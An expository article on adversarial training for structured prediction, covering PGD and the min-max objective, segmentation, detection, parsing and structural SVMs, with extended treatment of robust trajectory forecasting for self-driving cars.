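# Adversarial training for structured prediction, with trajectory forecasting as the main case

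## Adversarial training of classifiers and the task of trajectory forecasting

Adversarial training makes machine-learning models less sensitive to small, deliberately chosen changes in their inputs. During training, an algorithm alters each input, within set limits, to increase the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered version. Researchers developed the method on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Many other models produce outputs with many interdependent parts, such as a path, a grammatical tag for every word in a sentence, or a label for every pixel in an image. These are called structured outputs, and adversarial training has to be adapted for them. One task with structured outputs is trajectory forecasting, in which a self-driving car's software predicts where the vehicles and pedestrians around it will be over the next few seconds,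 and a wrong forecast can cause a collision.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that a change too small for a person to notice could switch an image network's prediction more or less at will, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Adversarial training addresses this weakness. In a standard example, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a classifier correctly labels a photograph "panda" but mislabels a copy that looks identical to the human eye. Random noise of the same size is a much milder test, because the harmful change has to point in a particular direction. The 2013 paper also found that images made to fool one network often fooled others, even networks with a different number of layers or different training data.

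### The min-max objective

Most later work starts from the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the problem. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ (the adjustable numbers inside a network) that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number measuring how far the output lies from the right answer. Mądry and colleagues put an opponent inside the average:

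minimize over θ:  E [ max over δ ∈ S of L( f(X + δ), Y ) ]

Here X is the input, Y the right answer, f the model with parameters θ, and E the average over the data. The opponent adds a perturbation δ, chosen from the allowed set S, to the input. For each input, the inner maximization attacks the model by searching for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimization then adjusts θ to lower the loss on those worst cases.

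The set S defines which changes count as "small", and someone has to choose it. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by at most ε, independently of its neighbours. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 120 may take any value from 112 to 128. This choice is fairly easy to justify for images, since a panda is still recognisable after every pixel has changed by 8. Deciding what counts as a small change to a recorded drive is harder.

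The formula is useful because it does not refer to any particular attack. If the average worst-case loss is close to zero, then hardly any input has an allowed perturbation that does much damage, whatever method an attacker uses to search for it. But this holds only for the true maximum. A practical search may not find the worst δ, so the loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

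### One training step

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8.

The program draws a batch of images and gives each a random starting δ inside the allowed set. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, that is, the direction in which each pixel would have to move for the loss to rise. It keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every pixel by 2 in the indicated direction. If the result lies outside S, the program puts it back at the nearest allowed point, an operation called projection and written Π:

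δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( ∇_δ L( f(X + δ), Y ) ) )

with step size α = 2. When S is a box around the image, projection just means clipping. A pixel that began at 120 and drew a random start of 125 might go to 127, then to 129, which is outside the box and becomes 128. (The method climbs the loss, so "descent" is a slightly perverse name for it. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

After the seventh step, the program freezes δ, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed images, and shifts θ a little in the opposite direction. That completes one step of training. The program must search again for the next batch, because the worst perturbation for the old parameters may not be the worst for the new ones. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown from this searching at more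 than tenfold compared with ordinary training.

Taking a single large step, as the fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) does, would avoid most of that computation. Mądry and colleagues tested this, and it failed badly. The figures below give the percentage of test images that their larger CIFAR-10 network classified correctly.

| Training data | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps |
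|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| One-step adversarial examples | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD adversarial examples | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The network in the middle row looks almost immune until it is tested against a stronger attack, because it overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step method produces. This is why researchers care about the quality of the inner maximization, and why any defence tested only against the attack used to train it deserves suspicion.

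To test whether PGD is a strong enough attack, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The perturbations it found lay far apart, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that there might be isolated perturbations with higher loss that such attacks rarely find. This is decent evidence that PGD is strong enough for image classifiers, but it does not necessarily apply to models with a different kind of output.

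Nine years on, classifiers have improved a good deal. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same ε of 8 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. However, adversarially trained models are still less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. For 96 of the CIFAR-10 models at this ε, Bunzel found a published accuracy for an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean images than these counterparts. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points.

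Practitioners can partly choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, trains on L(f(X), Y) + max L(f(X), f(X + δ))/λ. The first term is the clean loss, and the second penalizes how far the output moves under attack. Only the first term uses the true answer Y. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, increasing the weight 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

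### When the gradient at the worst perturbation is valid

Training should lower the worst-case loss, φ(θ) = max over δ of L(f(X + δ), Y). Changing θ can change both the loss at the current worst δ and which δ is the worst. The training step above ignores the second effect because it treats δ as a constant when differentiating with respect to θ.

Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, gives conditions under which this is exactly right. The set S must be compact (for perturbations of an image, closed and bounded). The loss must be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously in θ and δ together. And a single perturbation δ* must attain the maximum. Then

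∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L( f(X + δ*), Y )

because close to θ the worst-case loss behaves just like the loss at δ*. If several perturbations tie for worst, φ can have a kink, and all that survives is a statement about directions: when θ moves in some direction, φ changes at the largest of the rates belonging to the tied perturbations.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, so the loss itself is not differentiable everywhere. PGD returns an approximate local maximum, but the theorem requires a global one. The worst perturbation may also not be unique. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, consider uniqueness too strong an assumption for most real situations.

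Mądry and colleagues responded to the first two problems. They argued that the kinks fill so little of the parameter space that training should practically never land on one, and that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set S′, so the step still makes progress against an opponent confined to S′. The first reply seems reasonable in practice. The second weakens the claim considerably, since S′ is not the set the defence was meant to cover. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) constructs a one-layer ReLU network in which mistaking the wrong point for the maximum gives a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

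Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that, even when several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them can lower the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is nonzero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refuted this with a counterexample in which such a step raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

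This can happen with just two parameters. Suppose two perturbations tie for worst, and the loss has gradient (1, 1) under the first and (−2, 1) under the second. If PGD returns the first, a step against its gradient changes the parameters by (−η, −η), where η is the learning rate. The loss falls by 2η under the first perturbation but rises by η under the second, so the worst-case loss rises. A step of (0, −η) would have lowered both. The original proof relied on the inference that, because moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, moving against it must lower it. This inference fails at a kink.

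Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that combines the gradients from several adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it produced faster gains early in training than PGD and made training more stable. But they also report that PGD training still works better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalization (layers that rescale the signals inside a network), and that current theory cannot explain why. The main evidence for PGD training is therefore its repeated success on classifiers, so anyone who applies it to another kind of model needs new evidence that it works there.

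### Forecasting where road users will move

A trajectory forecaster predicts the future movements of the road users in a scene from their recent past. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses N for the number of agents (vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians), X for their states at the last H time steps, and Y for their states at the next T. The forecaster usually receives a map as well. Most recent forecasters return a probability distribution over futures, because a car approaching a junction may turn or go straight on. Each distinct, plausible future is called a mode.

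In a self-driving car, perception software turns camera and lidar signals into tracked objects, whose past positions make up the history given to the forecaster. On the road, this history normally contains some error even when nobody is attacking. The planner then uses the forecast to choose the car's own path. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, criticize the usual benchmarks for using histories free of perception errors and scoring forecasts without a planner, though a better forecasting score does not necessarily lead to better driving.

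An attacker can mislead a trajectory forecaster without breaking into its software. Cao and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker drives a carefully designed but inconspicuous route. That route becomes part of the forecaster's input history and makes it mispredict the path of a third vehicle, which is turning right. The self-driving car then speeds up when it should have slowed down, and hits the turning vehicle.

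The two most common datasets are nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse, whose first version was recorded in Pittsburgh and Miami. In the common nuScenes task, a model receives two seconds of history and predicts the next six seconds at two positions per second, so T = 12. In the first Argoverse benchmark, it predicts three seconds at ten positions per second, so T = 30.

Scoring usually relies on two distances. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over all predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is that distance at the last step. As an example, a car drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second, and a model predicts its position at three steps half a second apart. The coordinates give the distance forward and to the left, in metres.

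| Step | Actual position | Predicted position | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (5, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (12, 4) | 5 |

The ADE is (1 + 2 + 5)/3, or about 2.67 metres, and the FDE is 5 metres. If the same three distances came in reverse order, the ADE would be unchanged and the FDE would be 1 metre. When a forecaster outputs K futures, papers commonly report the best-of-K error, which scores only the future closest to what happened.

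The min-max objective can also be used for trajectory forecasting. Cao and colleagues write it with X as the history, Y as the future that followed, and L as the forecaster's ordinary training loss. They call this naive adversarial training, and one of the faults they list is that training often becomes unstable.

### Generative adversarial networks

Some forecasters are "adversarial" in a different sense. Social GAN, a well-known pedestrian forecaster, is a generative adversarial network (GAN). Its generator turns a history and a random latent code into a possible future. Its discriminator learns to distinguish generated futures from recorded ones, while the generator learns to produce futures that the discriminator cannot tell apart from recorded ones. Like adversarial training, this is a min-max problem, which is presumably why both are called adversarial. But in a GAN the adversary is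 a trained network that judges outputs, the recorded histories are unchanged, and the aim is realistic motion. In adversarial training the adversary is a search, run anew on each batch, that alters the inputs, and the aim is to withstand such alterations. The two can be combined. Cao and colleagues wrote their training objective so that a GAN's loss can replace L.

### What a classifier has and a forecaster lacks

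Adversarial training of classifiers relies on each training image having one correct label that stays correct under every perturbation in S, so the same Y can be used for the original and all its altered copies. In forecasting, as Cao and colleagues write, "there is no single correct answer". The recorded future is one of several that could have happened, and an altered history may lead to a different one.

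A classifier also chooses from a fixed set of labels, ten on CIFAR-10. An attacker can target each wrong label in turn, and the output is a short list of probabilities that is easy to compare before and after an attack. The nuScenes forecast for a single car, however, consists of 24 numbers. Each can take any value, but the sensible values for each depend on the others.

Finally, a label is either right or wrong, so it is clear when an attack has succeeded, and Bunzel can summarise a model's robustness in a single figure, 75.28%. A forecast is always off by some distance, so if an attack raises the error from 1.2 metres to 1.9, someone has to decide whether that counts as a failure. The answer may depend on whether the extra 70 centimetres lie along the lane or across it.

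## Measuring error when an output has many parts

The min-max objective contains a single loss L, which the adversary raises and the learner lowers. For a classifier, L is usually the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. Raising this loss lowers p, and a low enough p makes the answer wrong. For a structured output, L is usually the sum of the parts' errors. This sum can grow a great deal without any more parts becoming wrong, so a higher loss may not mean a more successful attack.

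### Semantic segmentation

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or sky. It in effect performs 100,000 or more classifications at once, and the standard loss averages the cross-entropy over all pixels. An attack has to cause errors at all of these pixels with a single perturbation of the image.

In a simple example, an image has two pixels, and each belongs to one of two classes. Before the attack, the model mislabels pixel 1, giving the right label a probability of 0.01, and labels pixel 2 correctly with a probability of 0.6. The attack can make only one of two changes.

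| | Loss at pixel 1 | Loss at pixel 2 | Total | Wrong pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 4.61 | 0.51 | 5.12 | 1 |
| Pixel 1 pushed to 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.51 | 9.72 | 1 |
| Pixel 2 pushed to 0.4 | 4.61 | 0.92 | 5.53 | 2 |

An attack that maximizes the total loss makes the first change, even though it adds no new error. The gradient also favors the pixel that is already wrong. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the model's raw score for the right label has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label. This is 0.99 at the pixel that is already wrong and only 0.4 at the one the model still labels correctly.

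Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, split the sum into correctly and wrongly labelled pixels and gave the two groups different weights:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss over correct pixels) + λ · (loss over wrong pixels)

At step t of a T-step attack, λ = (t − 1)/2T. In a ten-step attack, λ is 0 at the first step, so only correctly classified pixels count toward the loss. By the last step it is 0.45, and correctly and incorrectly classified pixels count almost equally. Keeping λ at 0 throughout works less well, because some misclassified pixels return to the right label once the loss no longer includes them.

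The researchers then trained segmentation networks on these attacks and scored the networks by mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels where the prediction and the truth both have that class, divided by the number where at least one does, and mIoU is the average over all classes. The figures below are mIoU in percent for one network design, PSPNet, under a 100-step PGD attack with ε = 8. Cityscapes contains street scenes, and PASCAL VOC contains everyday photographs.

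| Attack used in training | Cityscapes | PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 3 steps | 3.95 | 13.89 |
| SegPGD, 3 steps | 13.04 | 14.49 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 22.80 | 16.97 |
| SegPGD, 7 steps | 23.13 | 19.23 |

Reweighting helped in every row, but by very different amounts. On both datasets, running plain PGD for four more steps helped more than reweighting a three-step attack. So reweighting partly makes up for running too few steps.

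Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, went further in changing the attacker's loss. One of their attacks drops misclassified pixels from the cross-entropy. Another does the same but gives more weight to pixels of rare classes, since mIoU counts every class equally. A third replaces cross-entropy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This divergence has an upper limit, and its gradient approaches zero as the predicted probability of the correct class does, so badly misclassified pixels stop influencing the search. Their test battery, SEA, runs all three attacks for 300 steps each and keeps the worst result.

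Published robustness figures fell sharply under stronger attacks. DDC-AT, an earlier adversarially trained network, scored an mIoU of 28.5% on PASCAL VOC when Gu and colleagues attacked it with ten steps of PGD, and 10.5% with a hundred. Under SEA, at the same ε of 8, it scored 0.0%. Even SegPGD can overestimate a model's robustness. On one of the robust networks that Croce and colleagues trained, it left 45.3% of pixels correct at ε = 12, while SEA left 28.1%.

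Croce and colleagues also tried the better attack losses in training and found no improvement over plain cross-entropy. They had expected this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence because it ignores badly wrong pixels, which is useful in an attack but harmful in training, where those pixels most need correcting. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weighted sum only for the attack and training the model with ordinary cross-entropy on a mixture of clean and attacked images. However, the perturbation then no longer maximizes the training loss, so Danskin's theorem would not justify the training step even if the attack found the exact maximum of its own loss.

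A better starting point did help Croce and colleagues. Segmentation networks normally start from an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and the researchers used an adversarially trained one instead. With two attack steps and 50 passes through the PASCAL VOC data, the network labelled 2.6% of pixels correctly at ε = 4 from the ordinary start and 86.7% from the robust start. With five attack steps, the figures were 86.7% and 88.6%, so here too a remedy that needed little extra computation mostly made up for using fewer attack steps.

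At ε = 8, the five-step network with the robust start still labelled 71.7% of pixels correctly, down from 92.7% on clean images. Its mIoU fell from 75.2% to 34.6%. The network therefore lost less than a quarter of its performance as measured by pixel accuracy, but more than half as measured by mIoU.

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object and names its class. Its training loss is the sum of a classification loss, for the class, and a localization loss, for the box. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, computed the gradient of each loss with respect to the image and found that the two gradients differed in size and often disagreed in direction. Changing the image to raise the sum may therefore be a poor compromise between attacking the classification and attacking the localization.

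They changed the inner maximization accordingly. For each training image, the program takes one step to raise only the classification loss and, separately, one to raise only the localization loss. It then computes the total loss on both altered images and trains on the one with the higher loss. The figures below are mean average precision on PASCAL VOC, a score out of 100 that counts a detection as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps the true one well enough. The attacks use ε = 8.

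| Loss attacked in training | Clean images | Classification attack | Localization attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localization only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Each separately, worse one kept | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Training on attacks against the summed loss, which directly copies the method used for classifiers, gave the lowest score on clean inputs and the weakest defence against classification attacks. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) likewise found that training on attacks against the total loss worked no better than using attacks against the classification loss alone, and sometimes worked worse.

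Using the sum as the target cannot in itself explain the gap, because Zhang and Wang still choose between their two images by total loss, and neither image can have a higher total loss than the true maximum. However, their search took only one step, and conflicting gradients probably do the most harm when no later steps can resolve them. Testing a longer search would show how much of the gap remains.

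The relative size of the losses is a separate problem from the direction of their gradients. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* (2021) points out that one task's loss can grow without limit and outweigh the other's, and proposes a cap on each. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) studies YOLO detectors, which add a third loss for whether a box contains any object. The gradients of this third loss also conflict with those of the other two.

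Even the best compromise in the table lowers the score on clean images by 24 points. Adversarial training also helps some parts of the output more than others. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that adversarially trained detectors under attack still place boxes fairly well but often get the class wrong.

### Tagging and parsing sentences

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word a category such as noun or verb. Dependency parsing links each word to the word it depends on, so that the sentence forms a tree. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attacked models for both tasks and faced a problem that does not arise when changing pixels. Changing "I am a writer" to "I fire a writer" replaces one word but also changes the correct tree. After one such change, the attacker no longer knows the correct output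 and so cannot compute a loss against it.

Their substitute for the right answer is the agreement of two other parsers. If A is the parser under attack and B and C are reference parsers of different designs, an altered sentence earns the score

s = −agree(A, B) − agree(A, C) + agree(B, C)

The score is high when B and C produce the same tree and A produces a different one. Reinforcement learning trains a separate network to rewrite sentences so that they score well, with further rewards for fluent English and for keeping the original meaning. Because the network rewrites whole sentences, it also avoids the problem that a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a small amount.

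Where the reference parsers agreed, parser A disagreed with them on at least one link in 89.0% of the rewritten sentences, compared with 40.7% of the originals. Human annotators checked 50 rewritten sentences and found real errors in 72% of them. The reference parsers are therefore usable for estimating error, but they seem to overstate the attack's strength.

To defend parser A, Han and colleagues retrained it with 2,000 rewritten sentences added to its training data, labelled with the tree on which B and C agreed. The share of words with the correct head on ordinary test sentences rose from 95.42% to 95.63%. Adding 2,000 ordinary news sentences instead, labelled in the same way, raised it to 95.51%, so extra data may account for almost half of the gain. On the human-checked attacks, the share of sentences with an error fell from 72% to 70%. The researchers report this as statistically significant,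 but it is a difference of one sentence in a sample of 50. The tagger's accuracy rose by a similarly small amount, from 97.55% to 97.68%.

This procedure is also weaker than the one the min-max objective describes, because the rewriting network generated its examples only once, against the old parser, and was never used to find the new parser's weaknesses.

### Robust structural support vector machines

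For one older family of models, the inner maximization has an exact solution. A structural support vector machine gives every candidate output y a score w·φ(X, y) and returns the output with the highest score. The vector φ lists features of input and output together, such as how often a noun follows "the", and w holds the learned weights. Training asks the right output Y to beat each alternative y by a margin Δ(Y, y), which is larger the more the two differ. The loss is the worst shortfall:

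ℓ(w) = max over y of [ Δ(Y, y) + w·( φ(X, y) − φ(X, Y) ) ]

Now let an adversary add a vector δ to the difference between the two feature vectors, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε whatever the alternative y. The loss gains a term w·δ. Since that term does not depend on y, the two maximizations separate:

max over y and δ = ℓ(w) + max over δ of w·δ = ℓ(w) + ε‖w‖*

Here ‖w‖* is the dual norm, the largest value of w·δ when ‖δ‖ ≤ 1. For example, if each feature may shift by at most 0.1 and w = (3, −1), the worst shift is (0.1, −0.1). It adds 0.4 to the loss, which is 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary therefore acts as a regularizer, a penalty on large weights like those practitioners already use against overfitting.

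Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, proved this for ellipsoidal sets of perturbations, where the penalty is a dual norm of suitably transformed weights. They also covered polyhedral sets, where the allowed perturbations satisfy Aδ ≤ b. Linear-programming duality then replaces the search over δ with new nonnegative weights v that satisfy Aᵀv = w, where w is the original weight vector, and the penalty is b·v. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, had established such an equivalence for the ordinary two-class support vector machine.

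Training this way requires no attack, so there is no risk of training against a weak one. In Torkamani and Lowd's experiments, the robust version did better than the standard one on real data whose distribution had drifted since training. But the argument requires a score that is linear in the features, so it does not apply directly to deep networks. It also assumes that the adversary perturbs the features rather than the input. Replacing one word in a sentence changes several features together, in ways that depend on the output. The set of allowed δ includes many shifts that no actual sentence could produce.

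### An adversary that chooses the labels

All the losses so far can be written as sums over the parts of an output, but some measures cannot. One is the F-score, the usual measure for models that mark the names in a text. It is twice the number of correctly marked words, divided by the number marked plus the number that should have been marked. Suppose a sentence of 20 words contains two one-word names. A model that marks nothing gets 18 words right and has an F-score of 0. A model that marks both names and two other words also gets 18 right, but its F-score is 4/6, or 0.67. The F-score can't be written as a sum of separate word errors because how much each mistake lowers the score depends on the rest of the output.

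Standard methods keep the training labels and replace the F-score with a loss that is easier to optimize. Wang, Rezaei and Ziebart (2017), in *Adversarial Structured Prediction for Multivariate Measures*, did the reverse. They kept the exact F-score and let an adversary replace the labels:

max over P, min over Q ∈ Ξ, of E[ F(Ŷ, Y′) ]

The predictor chooses a distribution P over complete labellings Ŷ, and the adversary chooses a distribution Q over labellings Y′ that serve as the truth. The set Ξ restricts the adversary to distributions that match the training data in certain averages, such as how often a capitalized word is part of a name. Without that restriction, the adversary could give any prediction a high error.

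This game leaves the inputs unchanged, so it does not protect against perturbed sentences and is not adversarial training in the usual sense. Its benefit is consistency. With unlimited data and rich enough features, the constraints force the adversary to reproduce the true distribution of labels, so the predictor maximizes the true expected F-score. Structural support vector machines lack this guarantee. *Distributionally Robust Graphical Models*, later work from Ziebart's group, notes that the main alternative, the conditional random field, is consistent but cannot use a custom measure in training.

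The full game is too large to write out. The payoff table for linking the words of a 5-word English sentence to those of its 8-word French translation would have about 10³¹ entries. The researchers instead started with a few labellings for each player, solved that small game, and added each player's best reply to the other's solution. They repeated the last two steps until no new labelling helped either player.

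With 300 training sentences from a standard news corpus, the game achieved an F-score of 66.3 on place names, compared with 52.1 for a conditional random field. With 3,000 sentences, the conditional random field did better on place names, 82.8 to 80.8, but worse on people, organisations and miscellaneous names. Optimizing the right measure seems to help most when data are scarce.

On word alignment, Wang and colleagues' game had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 13.3% for the structural support vector machine. A version of the game that replaced the alignment measure with a sum of costs over word pairs had an error rate of 14.5%. This result is consistent with the argument against summed losses, but that version was also restricted to matching words one to one, which may explain part of the difference.

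### Errors along the road and across it

Trajectory forecasts raise both problems. ADE is a sum over time steps, and what matters on the road is usually a property of the whole path, such as which lane it ends in.

ADE avoids the worst fault of summed cross-entropy. The gradient of a distance with respect to the predicted position has length 1 whatever the distance, so a position that is 5 metres off gets the same weight in the attack as one that is 10 centimetres off. With squared distances, it would get fifty times the weight. But ADE counts errors in every direction equally, while an attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs sideways error.

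Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore measured error in a chosen direction:

D = (1/T) Σ (p_t − s_t) · r_t, summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p_t is the predicted position at step t, s_t is the actual position, and r_t is a vector of length 1. For the longitudinal error, r_t points along the car's actual motion, from s_t towards s_{t+1}, or in the opposite direction. For the lateral error, it points to the left or right of that line. These four directions give four error measures, and an attacker can maximize any of them instead of ADE.

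The car in the earlier example is again driving straight ahead, this time in the middle of a lane 3.7 metres wide. In one forecast it slows down, and in another it drifts left. The coordinates (metres forward, metres left) and time steps are the same as before.

| Step | Actual position | Forecast A | Forecast B | Distance, both forecasts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | (5, 1) | 1 |
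| 2 | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | (10, 2) | 2 |
| 3 | (15, 0) | (12, 0) | (15, 3) | 3 |

Both forecasts have an ADE of 2 metres and an FDE of 3. Forecast A keeps the car in its lane, with a backward error of 2 metres and no lateral error. Forecast B has a leftward error of 2 metres and puts the car in the next lane, whose edge is 1.85 metres from the centre of its own. A self-driving car in that lane might brake for a manoeuvre that is not happening. (Forecast A is not harmless either, if the self-driving car is following close behind.)

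Zhang and colleagues treated an average deviation above 1.85 metres, half a lane width, as likely to affect driving. Across ten combinations of forecaster and dataset, 62.2% of their attacks exceeded that threshold. Attacks aimed sideways produced an average deviation of 2.03 metres, compared with 3.84 metres for attacks aimed along the road. Forecasts are evidently easier to shift along the road than sideways, so an attack that maximizes ADE will probably produce many speed errors, and training on such attacks may expose a model to few false lane changes.

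Because D is signed, errors in opposite directions cancel. On unaltered histories from Apolloscape, an urban driving dataset, the forecaster GRIP++ had an average leftward error of about −1 centimetre and an ADE of 1.97 metres. A near-zero D does not mean that a forecaster is accurate, so D is most useful when used together with ADE.

The half-lane threshold of 1.85 metres is only a rule of thumb. In one of the researchers' case studies, a car beside the self-driving car moved at most half a metre from its normal path, and the forecast's leftward error grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. Although that error was well below the threshold, the predicted path crossed the self-driving car's path. Under the planning logic of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, the self-driving car would have braked at 12 metres per second squared, which is harder than the software's limit for normal driving.

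Most research still reports only the undirected distances. *A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) found 17 papers, most of which used ADE and FDE, and judged these measures insufficient for showing what an attack does to a self-driving car. One alternative is to measure how much an error matters to the planner. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) reported both kinds of measure. Its attack raised the general errors by more than 50% and the planning-aware errors by more than 37%. A planning-aware measure could register the false lane change at 1.27 metres, though its result may change with a different planner.

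## Which changes to a recorded history count as an attack

For an image, the allowed set S is usually a box around the recorded pixel values. A similar box around the recorded positions of a car contains many sequences that no car could follow. Researchers disagree about whether those sequences belong in S, and the choice strongly affects how fragile a forecaster appears.

A very simple forecaster shows how much damage a small shift can do. It repeats the step between the last two observed positions, x₋₁ and x₀, so its forecast t steps ahead is

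x₀ + t · (x₀ − x₋₁)

Suppose an attacker may move each observed position by up to ε along the road. Moving x₀ forward by ε and x₋₁ back by ε makes the last observed step 2ε longer. The forecast t steps ahead moves by ε + 2tε = (2t + 1)ε, and no other allowed change moves it further. With ε = 0.5 metres and the 12 steps of the nuScenes task, the last predicted position moves by 12.5 metres, and the average over all 12 is 7 metres. If the attacker makes the same two shifts sideways, the predicted car ends up more than three lanes away. Moving both positions 0.5 metres in the same direction would shift the forecast by only 0.5 metres.

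At least one neural forecaster works somewhat like this. Zhang and colleagues found that FQA, one of the three models they attacked, relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier positions have little effect.

However, the altered history looks like odd driving. In the table below, a car travels at a steady 10 metres per second, and the attacker makes the two half-metre shifts.

| Time (s) | Recorded position (m) | Altered position (m) | Altered speed over the last step (m/s) |
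|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −15 | −15 | – |
| −1.0 | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| −0.5 | −5 | −5.5 | 9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 12 |

The car seems to brake and then accelerate at 6 metres per second squared (m/s²), about the most an ordinary car can do. With ten positions per second, as in Argoverse, the same two shifts would imply an acceleration of 150 m/s². The implied acceleration is inversely proportional to the square of the time between positions, so sampling five times as often makes it 25 times as large.

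### A limit on each coordinate

The simplest definition of S ignores this problem. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao and colleagues let each coordinate change by up to 0.5 metres, or 1 metre in a second set of tests, with no limit on speed or acceleration. They call this an "idealized threat model". PGD needs no adaptation, since clipping each coordinate brings a perturbation back within these bounds.

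The 1-metre figure comes from Zhang and colleagues. A lane in their data is about 3.7 metres wide and a car about 1.7, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. A box exceeds that margin at its corners, which lie 1.41 metres from the centre, so a car on a road diagonal to the coordinate axes could cross the lane marking.

Attacks within this box greatly increase forecast error. Cao and colleagues report that the best-of-five ADE of AgentFormer, a transformer-based forecaster, rose from 1.86 metres to 5.09 with the half-metre bound and to 8.57 with the 1-metre bound.

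### Limits taken from recorded driving

Zhang and colleagues limited the changes to keep the altered path drivable. Every position must stay within 1 metre of the recorded one. The car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset, a range that covers 99.7% of recorded values if they are normally distributed. The check includes three recorded positions on either side of the altered stretch so that the path joins up naturally.

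These limits each depend on several positions, so clipping each coordinate separately no longer works. Zhang and colleagues shrink the whole perturbation, replacing δ with γδ, where γ is the largest number between 0 and 1 for which every limit is satisfied. In the example above, a limit of 4 m/s² would give γ = 2/3. The half-metre shifts would become 33 centimetres, and the last predicted position would move by 8.3 metres instead of 12.5.

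Shrinking all the shifts by the same factor is easy to compute, but it is not a true projection, which would give the nearest allowed point. Suppose the search proposes shifts of 1.5 and 0.5 metres at two positions, and only the 1-metre limit applies. The nearest allowed shifts are 1 and 0.5 metres, but shrinking gives 1 and 0.33, so a violation at one position weakens the attack at every position. Tan, Wang and Kantaros (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors*, applied the same limits to attacks that steer a forecast towards a path the attacker chooses, but shrank the shift at each time step separately. They acknowledge that a nearer allowed point may still exist.

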